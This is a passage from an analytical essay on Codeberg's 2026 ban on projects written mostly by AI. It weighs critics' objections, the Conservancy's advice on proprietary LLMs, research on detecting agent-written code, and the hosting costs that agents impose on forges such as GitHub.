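This is why a rule about the share of AI-written code worries him. The share measures behaviour, and by his account a careful user and a careless enthusiast may have equally high shares. The careful user might have rejected half of the agent's output and reworked the rest of the design around the agent's weaknesses, but the share wouldn't reflect this.

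This definition is convenient for someone who uses an agent all the time, because it leaves hardly any room for a moderate who doesn't. Ronacher argues persuasively that people should use coding agents before judging how well they work, but some objections to AI don't depend on how well the agents work. Codeberg's administrators know from their own work what crawlers do to their servers and what a replacement drive costs, and using Claude for a month wouldn't teach them more about either. Ronacher also concedes that people who refuse a technology are sometimes right before everyone else, and gives cryptocurrency as an example.

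Not all moderates object to the rule either. Alfman, the OSnews reader who defends AI assistants, was happy with it. People who use agents for a minority of their code can stay without breaking any rule. Ronacher's prediction is more plausible for developers like him, who let agents write most of the code and take responsibility for it.

### A harsher ban or a narrower one

Ronacher thinks Codeberg should have been clearer about its objection. If it wants no LLM involvement, "it should say so". If it objects to spam and heavy use of resources, it should write rules about those. Either choice would avoid the word "mostly". Under a total ban, developers who use agents would know to go elsewhere, although moderators would still struggle to detect secret use. Limits on storage or CI/CD use would apply to everyone, and a host can measure both without knowing how the code was written.

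Although Ronacher wants AI-built software on Codeberg, he prefers an even stricter ban because he puts predictability first, and developers can plan around a clear refusal. A strict ban would drive out more of the people in the middle, including some whom the present clause leaves alone. SourceHut chose a clear refusal a month later.

Codeberg could reply that it has a third objection, that a project can damage collaboration even if it uses few resources. A rule requiring someone to understand and maintain the code would fit neither of Ronacher's options. It would also differ from the clause that passed, so this reply defends Codeberg's aims better than the clause's wording.

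The democratic process may well have led to the poor line, though Ronacher treats the two as separate matters. Voting probably made it hard to agree on a single clear reason, since supporters with different aims could all accept the word "mostly". A founder writing the terms alone could have picked one purpose and fitted the rule to it.

### Taking power back from large companies

Ronacher ends the essay by saying he believes that LLMs, "if used well", can help free software "reclaim control and take power away from large corporations". He doesn't explain how. Most likely, they would help by supplying labour. Many commercial products survive because a few volunteers can't build and maintain a rival on their own, and coding agents make that more feasible. If he is right, a forge that rejects programs written mostly by AI could be rejecting some of the best competitors to the companies it distrusts.

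The problem is that large companies also sell the most capable models. A volunteer who uses Claude to replace a commercial program stops depending on one vendor but may need another to maintain the replacement. Codeberg goes further and says that LLMs are making ordinary computers and phones more expensive, so people buy weaker devices and end up renting computing power from the cloud companies that bought up the hardware.

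Models that people run on their own machines would avoid some of this dependence, and in May Ronacher published an essay on making them better. The clause doesn't distinguish between a program written with a freely available model on the developer's own computer and one written with Codex, even though the developer using the local model depends far less on a large company. That would be strange if Codeberg mainly wanted to limit corporate power over free software.

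## Developers who say the ban shuts them out

Ronacher mainly wants a host to be predictable. Other developers took the ban more personally. Some work with coding agents, read the code the agents write, and would have liked Codeberg to welcome them. Others write all their code by hand and could stay on Codeberg without changing anything, but they don't want a free-software host to exclude whole categories of free software.

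### Careful users of AI

Many of the complaints from agent users come from anonymous commenters. One, who writes both open-source and closed-source software, claimed to use AI responsibly and to do more and better work with it. This commenter wanted to be welcome on Codeberg and doubted that the association could tell careful use of AI from careless use.

Lenient moderation can only partly satisfy a developer like this. The informal guidelines would probably protect the developer's older projects and small experiments, but the members' declaration that LLMs are incompatible with responsible work on free software implies that nobody can use them responsibly for that work. In the same announcement, Codeberg acknowledges that many developers have embraced LLMs and that some rarely code by hand. It still lists projects written and maintained "with heavy use of LLMs" among those that may no longer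 be welcome, however carefully the author reads the code.

Another anonymous commenter, who was sceptical of LLMs, had been thinking of moving an organisation's entire codebase to Codeberg, but now considered the site unusable because nobody could guarantee that the organisation would never use an LLM.

The rule doesn't require that guarantee. If the organisation's project has 200,000 lines of hand-written code, agents would have to add more than that before most of the code was AI-written, and the project's long history would probably protect it even then. New projects are a bigger problem because they have no history and an agent could write most of one in its first week. An organisation that wants to keep all its code in one place might go elsewhere because of a single project like that.

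A third commenter, who doesn't use LLMs at all, was afraid of having to check every incoming patch for signs of AI. The guidelines address this concern fairly well, since they generally exempt maintainers who accept AI-written patches from other people.

Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, publicly asked Codeberg about an operating system called Puu OS before publishing it. Puu OS includes software for running LLMs on one's own machines, so that people who want them can depend less on online services. Sakkinen had built it by hand over at least five months and planned to maintain it for a long time. The clause doesn't forbid such a project, since a person wrote it. But the guidelines could still apply, because they discourage projects "heavily tied" to LLMs and mention AI-written tools only as an example. Sakkinen didn't want to use GitHub either, for fear of attracting people who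 get "excited" about AI.

In the same posts, Sakkinen said that plugins for the coding agent Pi were on GitHub, "as the policy instructs", and that hand-coded experiments were on Codeberg. Sakkinen wasn't complaining about the policy and thought this was a sensible place to draw the line. But much of the plugins' code is also hand-written, so the clause may not forbid all of them. A considerate developer may therefore keep more code off Codeberg than the rule requires.

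### Using proprietary AI to write free software

Agent users also argue that AI is good for free software. Many projects depend on one or two people with little spare time. If an agent lets one person maintain more programs, users get more free software, and some of it may replace commercial products. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, holds a similar view. According to *Histomat of F/OSS* (2026), by the programmer Hong Minhee, he thinks LLMs help small teams compete with large companies, as open source did in the 1990s.

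Supporters of this view point out that established projects already use LLMs. マリウス notes that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers an LLM a tool and "clearly a useful one". This is good evidence that experienced maintainers can use AI well, but weaker evidence about a new project with one author and no reviewers. Codeberg's guidelines also already protect most projects with a long history.

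A more direct benefit to users has appeared since the vote. Denver Gingerich works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft licences. In *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, Gingerich (2026) described a growing number of reports from people who had gained control of their own devices, which the makers had locked against modification. Nearly all had used an LLM. The reports cover only successes, so they don't show how often people tried and failed, but they lend some support to Ronacher's claim that AI can take power away from large companies.

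But most of the leading tools are proprietary, so their owners don't let users study, change and share them. Bradley Kühn, the Conservancy's policy fellow, has defended using proprietary tools in some circumstances. In *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage*, Kühn (2026) argued that writing a proprietary program harms everyone who ever uses it, while using one harms only the user, as long as they don't encourage others to use it too. On this view, a developer should use some proprietary software if doing so can spare many people from it.

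Kühn's main example is GNU, the project that Richard Stallman started in the 1980s to replace the proprietary operating system Unix. Stallman wrote a text editor that ran on Unix, and it was working well in less than a year. The GNU developers then used proprietary compilers to build a free one, GCC. For at least 15 years, free-software developers worked on systems that were partly proprietary. The purest approach would have been to write everything from the lowest level up without proprietary software, and Kühn estimates that three to five people working full time would have needed about a decade to produce the basics that way.

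The Software Freedom Conservancy soon applied the same reasoning to LLMs, which the essay doesn't discuss. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* calls the use of LLMs, including proprietary ones, "an appropriate strategic compromise" when it can massively speed up improvements to free software. Under the recommendations, contributors should study the output until they understand it in depth, disclose which system they used and how, keep records of their prompts, and keep their own skills from declining.

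The Conservancy published this advice in June 2026, before Codeberg's vote, and it doesn't fully support either side. Of its fourteen recommendations, listed in order of importance, the first is to support people who reject LLMs altogether, and the strategic compromise is eleventh. The Conservancy also supports project leaders who refuse all AI-written contributions, but it doesn't want projects to shun the people who offer them. A maintainer can refuse a patch and still thank the contributor and gently explain why. *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) presents all this as best practice rather than requirements, and it covers contributions to projects, not what a forge should host.

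### The case against the compromise

Many people who replied to the Software Freedom Conservancy on social media were furious. One wanted no "proprietary black box" at the heart of free-software projects. Another thought generative AI was meant to take control of programming from developers and give it to the owners of the models. A third argued that using a MacBook mainly harms the user, whereas using an LLM harms everyone through its demands on water and labour and the power it gives a few rich people.

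Kühn answered that proprietary software had always threatened to take control away from developers, and that free software had still made progress by turning its opponents' tools against them. Copyleft, for example, uses copyright, which normally restricts copying, to keep software free. Kühn also denied that using proprietary software harms only the user, since it can spread document formats that are hard to edit without a particular program. This is reasonable, but it weakens Kühn's own essay, which treats the harm to others as negligible. If using a tool harms other people, a developer has to weigh that harm against the benefit of the free software they produce.

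The comparison with GNU has another weakness. The GNU developers needed a proprietary compiler only until GCC could compile itself, whereas a developer who lets Claude write most of a program may need Claude again for every major change. Developers who follow the Conservancy's advice to understand the code and keep their skills could carry on by hand or switch to a free model, but those who don't understand the program could do neither.

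GNU also raises no comparable problem of consent, because the companies that sold those compilers had not built them from the free-software community's own work. AI companies did train their models on free software, and the Conservancy thinks it is clear that every widely used model was trained on a lot of copyleft code. Hong, who is friendlier to LLMs than most of the Conservancy's critics, agrees that the companies ignored authors' wishes and never offered a working opt-out. A developer's care with an agent's output does not change how the company obtained its training data.

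Some replies were about the people who use AI rather than the tools. One person promised to keep shunning contributors who use it, and another said the thread had helped them decide whom to block. Kühn reported seeing people attack a contributor suspected of submitting AI-written code, in ways that would break most projects' codes of conduct. These exchanges predate Codeberg's vote and were not about Codeberg, but they make it more plausible that, as Ronacher predicted, AI users could feel unwelcome even when they follow the rules.

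### Freeing the models

Hong wants free-software developers to take LLMs back from the companies that own them. Hong's essay appeared in January 2026, six months before the vote, in reply to a blogger who wanted developers to block AI crawlers, leave GitHub and shun people who use AI tools. "Histomat" is short for historical materialism, the Marxist theory that new ways of producing things lead to new social arrangements.

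Hong is happy for companies to train models on free code but objects when they keep the models to themselves. In Hong's account, free-software licences have repeatedly had to catch up with companies that found new ways to take free code without giving back. Version 2 of the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, made companies supply source code with their programs. In 2007, version 3 dealt with manufacturers that supplied the code but locked their devices so that owners couldn't run a modified version. A related licence, the AGPL, covered companies that ran modified programs as online services and so never had to hand over a copy.

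Hong suggests the next step should be a "training copyleft". This licence would let anyone train a model on the code, but they would have to document the training data and release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Anyone who adapted the model would have to release their version too, even if they offered it only as an online service.

This plan has a legal problem that Hong partly concedes. Existing free licences permit use for any purpose, and a company could argue that training a model doesn't create a derived work. If courts decide that training needs no permission from the copyright holder, a company could ignore a new licence as easily as an old one. Code already released under the old licences would also stay available under them. Hong replies that people had similar doubts about earlier versions of the GPL, and that a licence puts social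 pressure on companies even when enforcement is imperfect.

Someone could agree with Hong and still support Codeberg's ban, at least until free models are good enough to replace the proprietary ones. But the ban does nothing to help develop those models, and the guidelines might hinder that work. The Conservancy wants people with the right skills to treat building freer AI systems as a high priority. Many of them would probably use LLMs to help write the software, and Codeberg warns that AI-written tools for using LLMs may not be welcome. Codeberg could easily make an exception for projects that reduce dependence on proprietary AI.

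### An objection from someone who codes by hand

The blogger マリウス does not need such an exception. In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス jokes that every project on the blog is the work of "100% human stupidity". None of them involves cryptocurrency either. マリウス had left GitHub only months earlier, because its interface had become slow, Microsoft had too much power over other people's code, and developers were reportedly losing their accounts for no good reason.

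The passage in Codeberg's announcement that most annoyed マリウス was about developers who work as if they had a community but have none. マリウス argues that this describes most free software. The typical developer works alone, and users request features and report bugs but contribute nothing else. マリウス has published small tools for decades without ever having a community in Codeberg's sense. By the usual standard, a personal project needs a working build, ideally a licence, and maybe a file explaining what it does.

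マリウス also criticizes Forgejo, the software Codeberg runs on. Forgejo began as a fork of Gitea, whose contributors had spent nearly six years building a community. マリウス finds it hard to accept a lecture about community from people who inherited theirs from Gitea.

マリウス gives no figures for how many free-software developers work alone, but the claim is plausible. One anonymous reader of the essay had about 100 repositories on GitHub, nearly all made without AI, and hardly anybody had ever shown interest in them. Another reader named important programs that depended on essentially one contributor, including the compression tool xz. In 2024, a developer discovered that someone had spent years winning the trust of xz's overworked maintainer to plant a backdoor. So a program can be valuable without much of a community, but its users may be safer if it has one.

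Other readers thought マリウス had defined a community too strictly, since reporting a bug is also a contribution. They are right, and their point narrows the disagreement between the two sides, because a small tool with a few dozen people reporting bugs is very different from the "ghost projects" that Codeberg complained about.

Codeberg's guidelines also tolerate AI-written scripts that would not have attracted a community even if a person had written them. The lack of a community counts against a project only if it is mostly AI-written, so マリウス's own tools are safe. The essay is most persuasive when it criticizes the announcement's tone. Codeberg could have complained about wasted resources without making people who code alone feel that their work was worth less.

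### Whether one ban leads to another

マリウス was troubled more by the ban on cryptocurrency projects than by the one on AI-written projects, and most by the idea of banning categories at all. Once a host bans a category, マリウス argues, it judges programs by whether they fit its opinions rather than whether they are legal, work or are useful. Each ban then makes the next one easier. A real problem appears, people blame an unpopular category, and the host bans the category without solving the problem. The people who applauded the first ban "rarely get asked about the second one". マリウス would have preferred labels and quotas.

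Several readers found it odd to call the ban censorship, since Codeberg had always been selective. One compared the site to a server on the social network Mastodon, where each community decides whom to host. Another was glad that マリウス planned to set up an independent public Git host, saying it is unhealthy for everyone to depend on one site. A third agreed with much of the essay but thought that a large forge with stricter standards might be more trustworthy or pleasant to use.

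These replies show that Codeberg may select projects, but they don't really address the prediction that more bans will follow. SourceHut's record gives that prediction some support, since it had already prohibited cryptocurrency projects when it banned AI-assisted code in August 2026. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) openly accepts that the forge has politics and suggests a limit on how they should shape its rules. For example, SourceHut wouldn't base its policies on its views about Palestine, because the staff don't know enough to do that wisely and it would cause controversy without helping anyone. They do know about software development and open source, so they feel able to make rules about AI.

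This limit would keep a forge out of many political disputes, but it would do little to protect unpopular kinds of software, because software is what a forge's staff know about. Codeberg's announcement sets no such limit. Codeberg's members must vote on each change to the terms, which makes a rapid series of bans less likely, although they approved bans on two categories at a single assembly.

The wording of the cryptocurrency rule supports マリウス's case more than the AI clause does. The AI clause gives two testable reasons, copyright and harmful code. The cryptocurrency rule is about content that harms Codeberg's reputation, which almost anything unpopular could do. In *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, even a user who was "notoriously not a cryptocurrency fan" called the rule a bad move.

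An anonymous commenter on Slashdot (2026) concluded that projects are safer on GitHub, arguing that Codeberg has a small and opinionated leadership, while GitHub has to keep most developers happy or face an outcry. The threat of an outcry protects popular kinds of software quite well, but it does less for an individual who loses an account and has no crowd to complain for them. That was one of the problems マリウス had wanted to get away from.

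### Who has left

The best-known project to leave is Helium, a web browser. Sudhanshu K (2026) reported on 22 August, in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*, that the project had removed its mirrors (copies of its repositories kept up to date in a second place) from the site. The headline mentions both bans, and it is unclear which one prompted the decision, so Helium's departure is weak evidence that developers are leaving over the AI rule.

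Helium also gave up less than the headline suggests. The project says it stores and works on its source code on GitHub, which is also the "source of truth" for its releases. It only had to drop a mirror, which is much easier than moving a project's main home with all its bug reports and contributors.

マリウス announced a plan to leave, blaming a host that changes its terms "on a whim" without giving ordinary users proper notice or a say. マリウス said the bans themselves were not the reason. A developer with the same complaint might have left over an unpopular rule about something else.

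Other projects were still moving to Codeberg. The organiser of a new Codeberg group for projects in the programming language Haskell invited people to move there from GitHub, calling GitHub increasingly unstable. *Haskell on Codeberg*, which contained the invitation, also warned that Codeberg's policy on LLMs and cryptocurrency made it unsuitable for some projects. GHCup, a program for installing Haskell's tools, moved anyway, as did a graphical version of it.

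There seems to be no count of projects that have left because of the ban. Codeberg had published no figures on its blog by late October, and a few named cases are too small a sample for a site with more than 300,000 repositories. Even a good count would leave out projects that never moved to Codeberg, and the ban may affect the site more through these than through departures. One commenter dropped a plan to move an organisation's code there, and Sakkinen's plugins stayed on GitHub.

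## Can anyone tell whether a project is mostly AI-written?

Many critics of the ban, and some of its supporters, doubt that Codeberg can apply it consistently. Moderators would have to agree on how to measure AI's share of a project and then find enough evidence to measure it. Agreeing on a measure is hard even when a developer is completely open about how they used AI.

### One project, several answers

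In an invented example, a developer wrote 10,000 lines of a book-cataloguing program by hand between 2017 and 2021, in 900 commits. In 2026 a coding agent rewrote 3,000 of those lines and added 12,000 new ones, in 150 commits. The developer chose the design, told the agent what to build and read the results.

The program now has 22,000 lines, and the agent wrote 15,000 of them, or 68 per cent, so the clause forbids it by line count. But the agent made only 150 of the 1,050 commits, or 14 per cent, so the program is mostly human work by that measure. If 9,000 of the agent's lines are automated tests and Codeberg doesn't count them, the agent's share of the lines falls to 46 per cent. Someone who cares most about who designed the program would credit the author regardless of these numbers.

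The clause is about what a project "consists" of, which fits lines of code better than commits or design decisions. But counting lines is unreliable too, because Git, the program that records a project's history, credits each line to whoever changed it last. If the author runs a tool that re-indents every file, Git will credit the author with thousands of lines that an AI agent wrote.

One commenter in the Lemmy thread *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law* thought "mostly" was deliberately vague and meant to ensure enough human input for the person sharing the code to hold the copyright under German law. If so, the author's design and corrections might matter more than the percentage of code written by AI, but Codeberg has not explained the word that way.

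The informal guidelines don't settle the case either, because the program's age counts in its favour and the author's heavy use of an agent counts against it. If the author had started in 2025, the program's age would no longer count in its favour, even though its line count and position under the clause would be the same.

### Where the clause and the guidelines disagree

Some simpler cases have a clear answer under each text, but not the same answer.

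| Invented project | Under the clause | Under the informal guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A small script that Claude wrote entirely | Forbidden | Discouraged, but likely to be tolerated |
| A generated program with an active community that maintains it | Forbidden | Unlikely to be affected |
| A program that is 40 per cent AI-written, by someone who uses an agent every day | Allowed | Possibly no longer welcome, because of "heavy use" |
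| A hand-written program for running LLMs | Allowed | Possibly no longer welcome, because of its close ties to LLMs |

In the first two cases, Codeberg is choosing not to enforce a rule strictly. The other two are more awkward because the guidelines discourage projects that the clause doesn't forbid. A moderator couldn't use the clause to remove either project, but the developers might leave anyway after reading that other places would suit them better.

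The guidelines make some decisions easier, because moderators can check a project's age, community and storage use without knowing who wrote the code. But "heavy use" is no more precise than "mostly", and moderators would need evidence of how the developer worked to establish either.

### Counting agents' signatures

The easiest evidence to find is a signature, such as the line Claude Code can add to a commit message naming Claude as a co-author. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for such traces. By combining several methods, it found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for commits made under Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent.

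Other tools leave far fewer traces. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by Codex, although a separate dataset contains 814,522 pull requests from it. They attribute the gap to squash-merging, in which a maintainer combines a pull request's changes into one new commit and the agent's name is lost. In an earlier dataset, Cursor, an AI code editor, had left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits.

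Signatures also depend on settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code users can replace the signature with any text and Cursor users can switch theirs off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its Visual Studio Code editor in three consecutive releases. Two developers who work the same way could therefore appear to have very different shares of AI-written code because one installed an update.

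A signature can also exaggerate the agent's role, since the same line may appear whether the agent wrote the whole commit or helped with part of it. Instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project, are even weaker evidence of how much an agent wrote. Such a file shows that the maintainers expect people to use agents, but an agent may have written most of the program or almost none of it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories for these files and analysed the instructions from 5,998 of the repositories.

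Still, signatures would be enough to identify some projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by October 2025, and found some in which agents had co-authored most of the commits. A moderator would hardly need a detector to judge a project like that if it had no history from before LLMs.

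### Detecting AI-written code without signatures

To test whether agents' commits can be recognized without their signatures, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and removed the explicit traces of agents. They trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's, then tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

Only about a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were by agents. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits from these projects, agents would have made about 59. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by people, and miss the other 30 agent commits.

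The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, not on the code. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. Given one Claude Code commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked the Claude commit as more likely to be AI-written 86 per cent of the time. This fell to 60 per cent when the two were of similar size, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A person who writes long, careful messages may therefore look like an agent in every commit, so combining results across a project wouldn't necessarily cancel out the mistakes.

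Detectors can also miss commits from new agents. When the researchers kept Claude Code out of the training data, one detector set up using other agents caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits.

These results may somewhat understate how accurately Codeberg could identify AI-written projects. The researchers counted every commit without a recognised AI signature as human, so some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned AI commits. Moderators who checked only projects that already looked suspicious would also find a higher share of AI-written commits, so fewer of their flags would be wrong. But the researchers studied established projects from before 2020, whereas Codeberg is mainly worried about new ones.

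Detectors that read whole files do better in some respects. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small language model on AI-written code and another on human code. Their detector compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each piece of a file. If the AI-trained version assigns much higher probabilities to the code, an AI probably wrote the file.

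In a test on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when hardly anyone was using LLMs to write code, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 per cent, depending on the version. In a hand-written project with 200 files, that would be one or two. But the rate varied by programming language, and in the worst case it was roughly ten times the average.

The detector was much weaker on files that a person and an AI had both written. On a scale from 0 to 100, one version scored 86 for files that an AI had written from a specification. It scored 61 when a person had started the file and an AI had finished it, and 50 when an AI had filled gaps in the middle. Labeling every file as human-written would have scored about 39 and 40 on those two mixed tests. Xu and colleagues consider their results an upper bound on how well the method would work in practice.

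These scores are also for detecting *any* AI involvement. To decide whether AI wrote most of a program, a moderator would need to know which lines it wrote, and the detector wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the lines in the old human code. At that rate, a fully hand-written program would still fall well short of appearing mostly AI-written, but a moderator could not distinguish a project that is 45 per cent AI-written from one that is 55 per cent.

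Other researchers had similar trouble with mixed code. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) had LLMs replace parts of real Python files, then tested whether two existing detectors could find the replacements. The better one scored 0.56 for individual lines and 0.48 for longer passages, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues later reached about 0.63 for lines on the same files.

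Developers can also try to fool a detector. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than a million code samples, found that most existing detectors failed to recognize AI-generated code when the LLM had been asked to write in a more human style. Training a detector on a small amount of disguised code largely fixed this. But existing detectors also worked poorly on programming languages and kinds of software outside their training data, and a general-purpose host has plenty of both.

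A detector might give Codeberg a reason to look more closely at a program that somebody generated in one go. It would be least reliable for projects like the book catalogue, where a person and an agent have both worked on the same files.

### Accusations and hidden traces

False accusations and hidden AI use, which Codeberg complained about in July, could both become more common because of the ban.

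A dispute on GitHub shows how hard it can be to settle whether code is AI-generated. A contributor to open-tv, a free media player, submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues describe the case without taking a side, because the commits carried no signature and the evidence fits both accounts. The maintainer could refuse such a large change whoever wrote it, but a host that wrongly removed a whole project on similar evidence would do more harm.

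People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. *Open Slopware* lists free-software projects "tainted" by LLMs, with suggested alternatives. Some entries rest on strong evidence, such as an official statement or a series of commits signed by Claude. Others don't concern the project's code. The password manager AliasVault is listed because its main site uses an apparently AI-generated avatar, and the audio program FineTune is listed because its Git settings ignore a file called CLAUDE.md. The list also includes the Linux kernel, whose maintainers were trying out LLMs and considering them for reviews.

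Unlike Codeberg's rule, the list is meant for people who want to avoid any AI involvement, and readers are asked not to use it to harass developers. Very few entries indicate how much of a program AI wrote. But somebody who thinks a single AI-assisted review taints a project could easily report one that neither the clause nor the guidelines exclude, and moderators would then have to deal with the complaint.

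Hostility came from both sides. The original list was on Codeberg, but LLM enthusiasts harassed its creator into taking it down, according to a press report quoted in *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS*. Other people maintained copies.

The argument over rsync, which prompted Ronacher's essay about online mobs, better shows what can happen to a developer who discloses AI assistance. Andrew Tridgell, who created the program, had credited dozens of commits to "tridge and claude". After version 3.4.3 broke some people's backups, users found those commits, and one angrily demanded that the developers stop vibe-coding the program. Tridgell acknowledged the faults and said they affected "valid (but unusual) use cases" that the project's tests didn't cover, according to the news report *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'*.

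According to OSnews, Tridgell also said that AI-generated security reports had been flooding the project. It needed many more tests and stronger defences, which meant a huge amount of work for Tridgell, who is retired. Using Claude was partly a response to other people's use of AI.

Some users reacted to the signature as much as to the faults. In *RIP rsync [AI Slop]*, a thread on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, one person was still looking for confirmation of the backup error but was "alarmed enough that Claude is involved". Broken backups are a good reason to be angry with any developer, but users would probably have treated the release as an ordinary bad update if Tridgell had left Claude's name out. Other maintainers could reasonably conclude that switching the signature off is safer.

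Codeberg's moderators would probably not act against a project like rsync, since it has a long history and many users. A new project has neither, so its developer has more reason to hide an AI agent's work. No one can know how many developers would do this, because those who succeed go undetected.

### Enforcement since July

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a removal, an appeal or a decided case under the clause, though moderators may have contacted developers privately or handled cases that attracted no attention. Codeberg doesn't seem to have published any criteria beyond the informal guidelines.

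Without systematic scanning, Codeberg will probably learn of cases from users' complaints or from heavy use of storage or CI/CD. Complaints are the riskier source, because people are most likely to report projects that are open about using AI, or developers they already dislike.

Codeberg hasn't explained how a developer could answer a complaint. Drafts and a detailed commit history would help, but not everyone keeps them. A moderator could ask the developer to explain how the program works, which would expose someone who had never read the code. But a careful user of AI agents would pass easily, so the test would not show who wrote the code.

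### Relying on honesty

Supporters can reply that the rule doesn't need to catch everyone. Every forge forbids people to upload code they have no right to share, although no moderator can trace where every file came from. Most people follow such a rule once they know about it, and moderators deal with the obvious violations. Codeberg also meant the change to send a signal about its mission.

This is a good answer for the clearest cases. Someone who generated a whole program last weekend knows without a detector that AI wrote most of it, and can easily host it somewhere else.

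Honesty helps much less when developers don't know whether their own projects are allowed. Ronacher, for example, could not assign percentages to his recent work. The book catalogue's developer could account to Codeberg fully and truthfully for every line and still not know whether the program was allowed. Codeberg could fix this without new technology by stating what it counts, whether tests are included and how much weight it gives to a project's history.

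Detection and honesty also came up in a debate about the game engine Godot, which tightened its own rules on AI-written contributions in July. In the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, one user called AI checkers "incredibly inaccurate" and complained that they treat clean, well-organised code as a sign of AI. Another thought detection was irrelevant because the policy was meant to help new contributors grow into maintainers. A third tried to be kind to anyone who admitted using AI, and advised people to "Just be open about it".

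That advice is easy to follow when an honest answer leads to a conversation. On Codeberg, a developer who admits that an agent wrote most of a new project is admitting to breaking the Terms of Use and has only the informal guidelines to rely on.

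## What AI-built projects cost a shared host

Even if Codeberg could identify every AI-written project, it is unclear how much removing them would save. The July announcement blames LLMs for three problems: crawlers overload the servers, drives have become far more expensive, and some hosted projects use a lot of storage and CI/CD for almost no users. Removing AI-written projects would directly reduce only the cost of hosting them.

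### Crawlers and drives

Crawlers put a heavy load on a forge because it has far more pages than files. In a repository with 200 files and 1,000 commits, a crawler that opens every file as it stood after every commit may request 200,000 pages, most of them identical to pages it has already fetched. An issue list that visitors can filter by any combination of ten labels has 1,024 versions, and the server has to search its database for each one.

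The number of pages crawlers can open depends slightly on what Codeberg hosts. If an agent adds 50 commits to that repository in an evening, crawlers have up to 10,000 more pages to open. Under the ban, they would still read everything else on Codeberg, and the ban might even attract them if AI companies prefer code that people wrote. One commenter thought Codeberg would be doing the companies' curation for them.

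The ban could reduce the number of drives Codeberg needs, but not their price. At €3,700 each instead of €700, ten drives cost €37,000 instead of €7,000. Codeberg would have to manage with two to get its bill back down to about €7,000. Removing AI-built projects could save that much only if they took up most of the space.

The server load from bots scraping Codeberg is easy to confuse with the load from hosting AI-generated code. One voting member recalled asking at the annual assembly about the server load mentioned in the presentation of the proposal. The member admitted to phrasing the question badly, and the answer was about the bots. This is one person's memory of a short exchange, but at least one voter seems to have left the meeting without learning whether hosting AI-generated code was a problem, which was the question that mattered most for the clause.

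### Heavy projects with few users

In its July announcement, Codeberg complained about ghost projects but gave no figures. In the Lemmy thread where spartanatreyu defended the ban, a user called badmin asked whether Codeberg had a "slop repo problem" at all, since people can easily publish careless AI-generated code on GitHub.

When SourceHut announced its own ban, its staff called vibe-coded projects "outliers in terms of resource usage". They said such projects tend to have needlessly complex CI/CD configurations, larger codebases and frequent commits, and that the load can cause outages. They added that the developer often then abandons the project.

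Administrators can see which projects keep their machines busy, so both accounts deserve some weight. But administrators mostly investigate projects that cause trouble. If a host has ten AI-built projects that run builds all night and a thousand that nobody has touched since they were created, the staff will remember the ten. They could be right about those ten and still overestimate the resources a typical AI-built project uses. SourceHut's staff had also read Codeberg's announcement, and they said openly that their reasons for the ban were mainly political and ethical. Neither host has supported its account with a comparison of AI-built and hand-written projects.

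### What agents have done to GitHub

GitHub has published more numbers. On 3 April 2026, its chief operating officer posted usage figures for GitHub Actions, its CI/CD service, and eddyg copied the post into a Hacker News discussion. Actions ran for 500 million minutes a week in 2023, 1 billion a week in 2025, and 2.1 billion so far in the week of the post. That last figure is equivalent to at least 208,000 machines running nonstop for a week.

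The growth continued through the summer. GitHub published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), in October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), more than 40 per cent of September's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. There were 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

In the same figures, other pull requests also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to around 160 million in September. Some of these may have involved agents in ways GitHub didn't count, but the pull requests counted as drafted by agents don't explain all of the growth. GitHub cited better models, better tools and more work running in the cloud, without singling out any one of them.

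GitHub responded by expanding. In October 2025 it started preparing for ten times its capacity, and by February it expected to need thirty times, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reported that GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes (160 million gigabytes) of storage during 2026. Codeberg, which was running on three servers in late 2025, can't respond in the same way.

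Even this wasn't enough to keep GitHub reliable. On 17 August the website, code review, automated builds and Copilot all stopped working for more than three hours. In *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, Bishop (2026) blamed AI coding tools for increasing demand faster than the company had planned for. Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that the new peak in traffic had caused "capacity failures". However, one of two incidents that GitHub explained in April was caused by a software fault rather than a lack of capacity, and it affected 2,092 pull requests.

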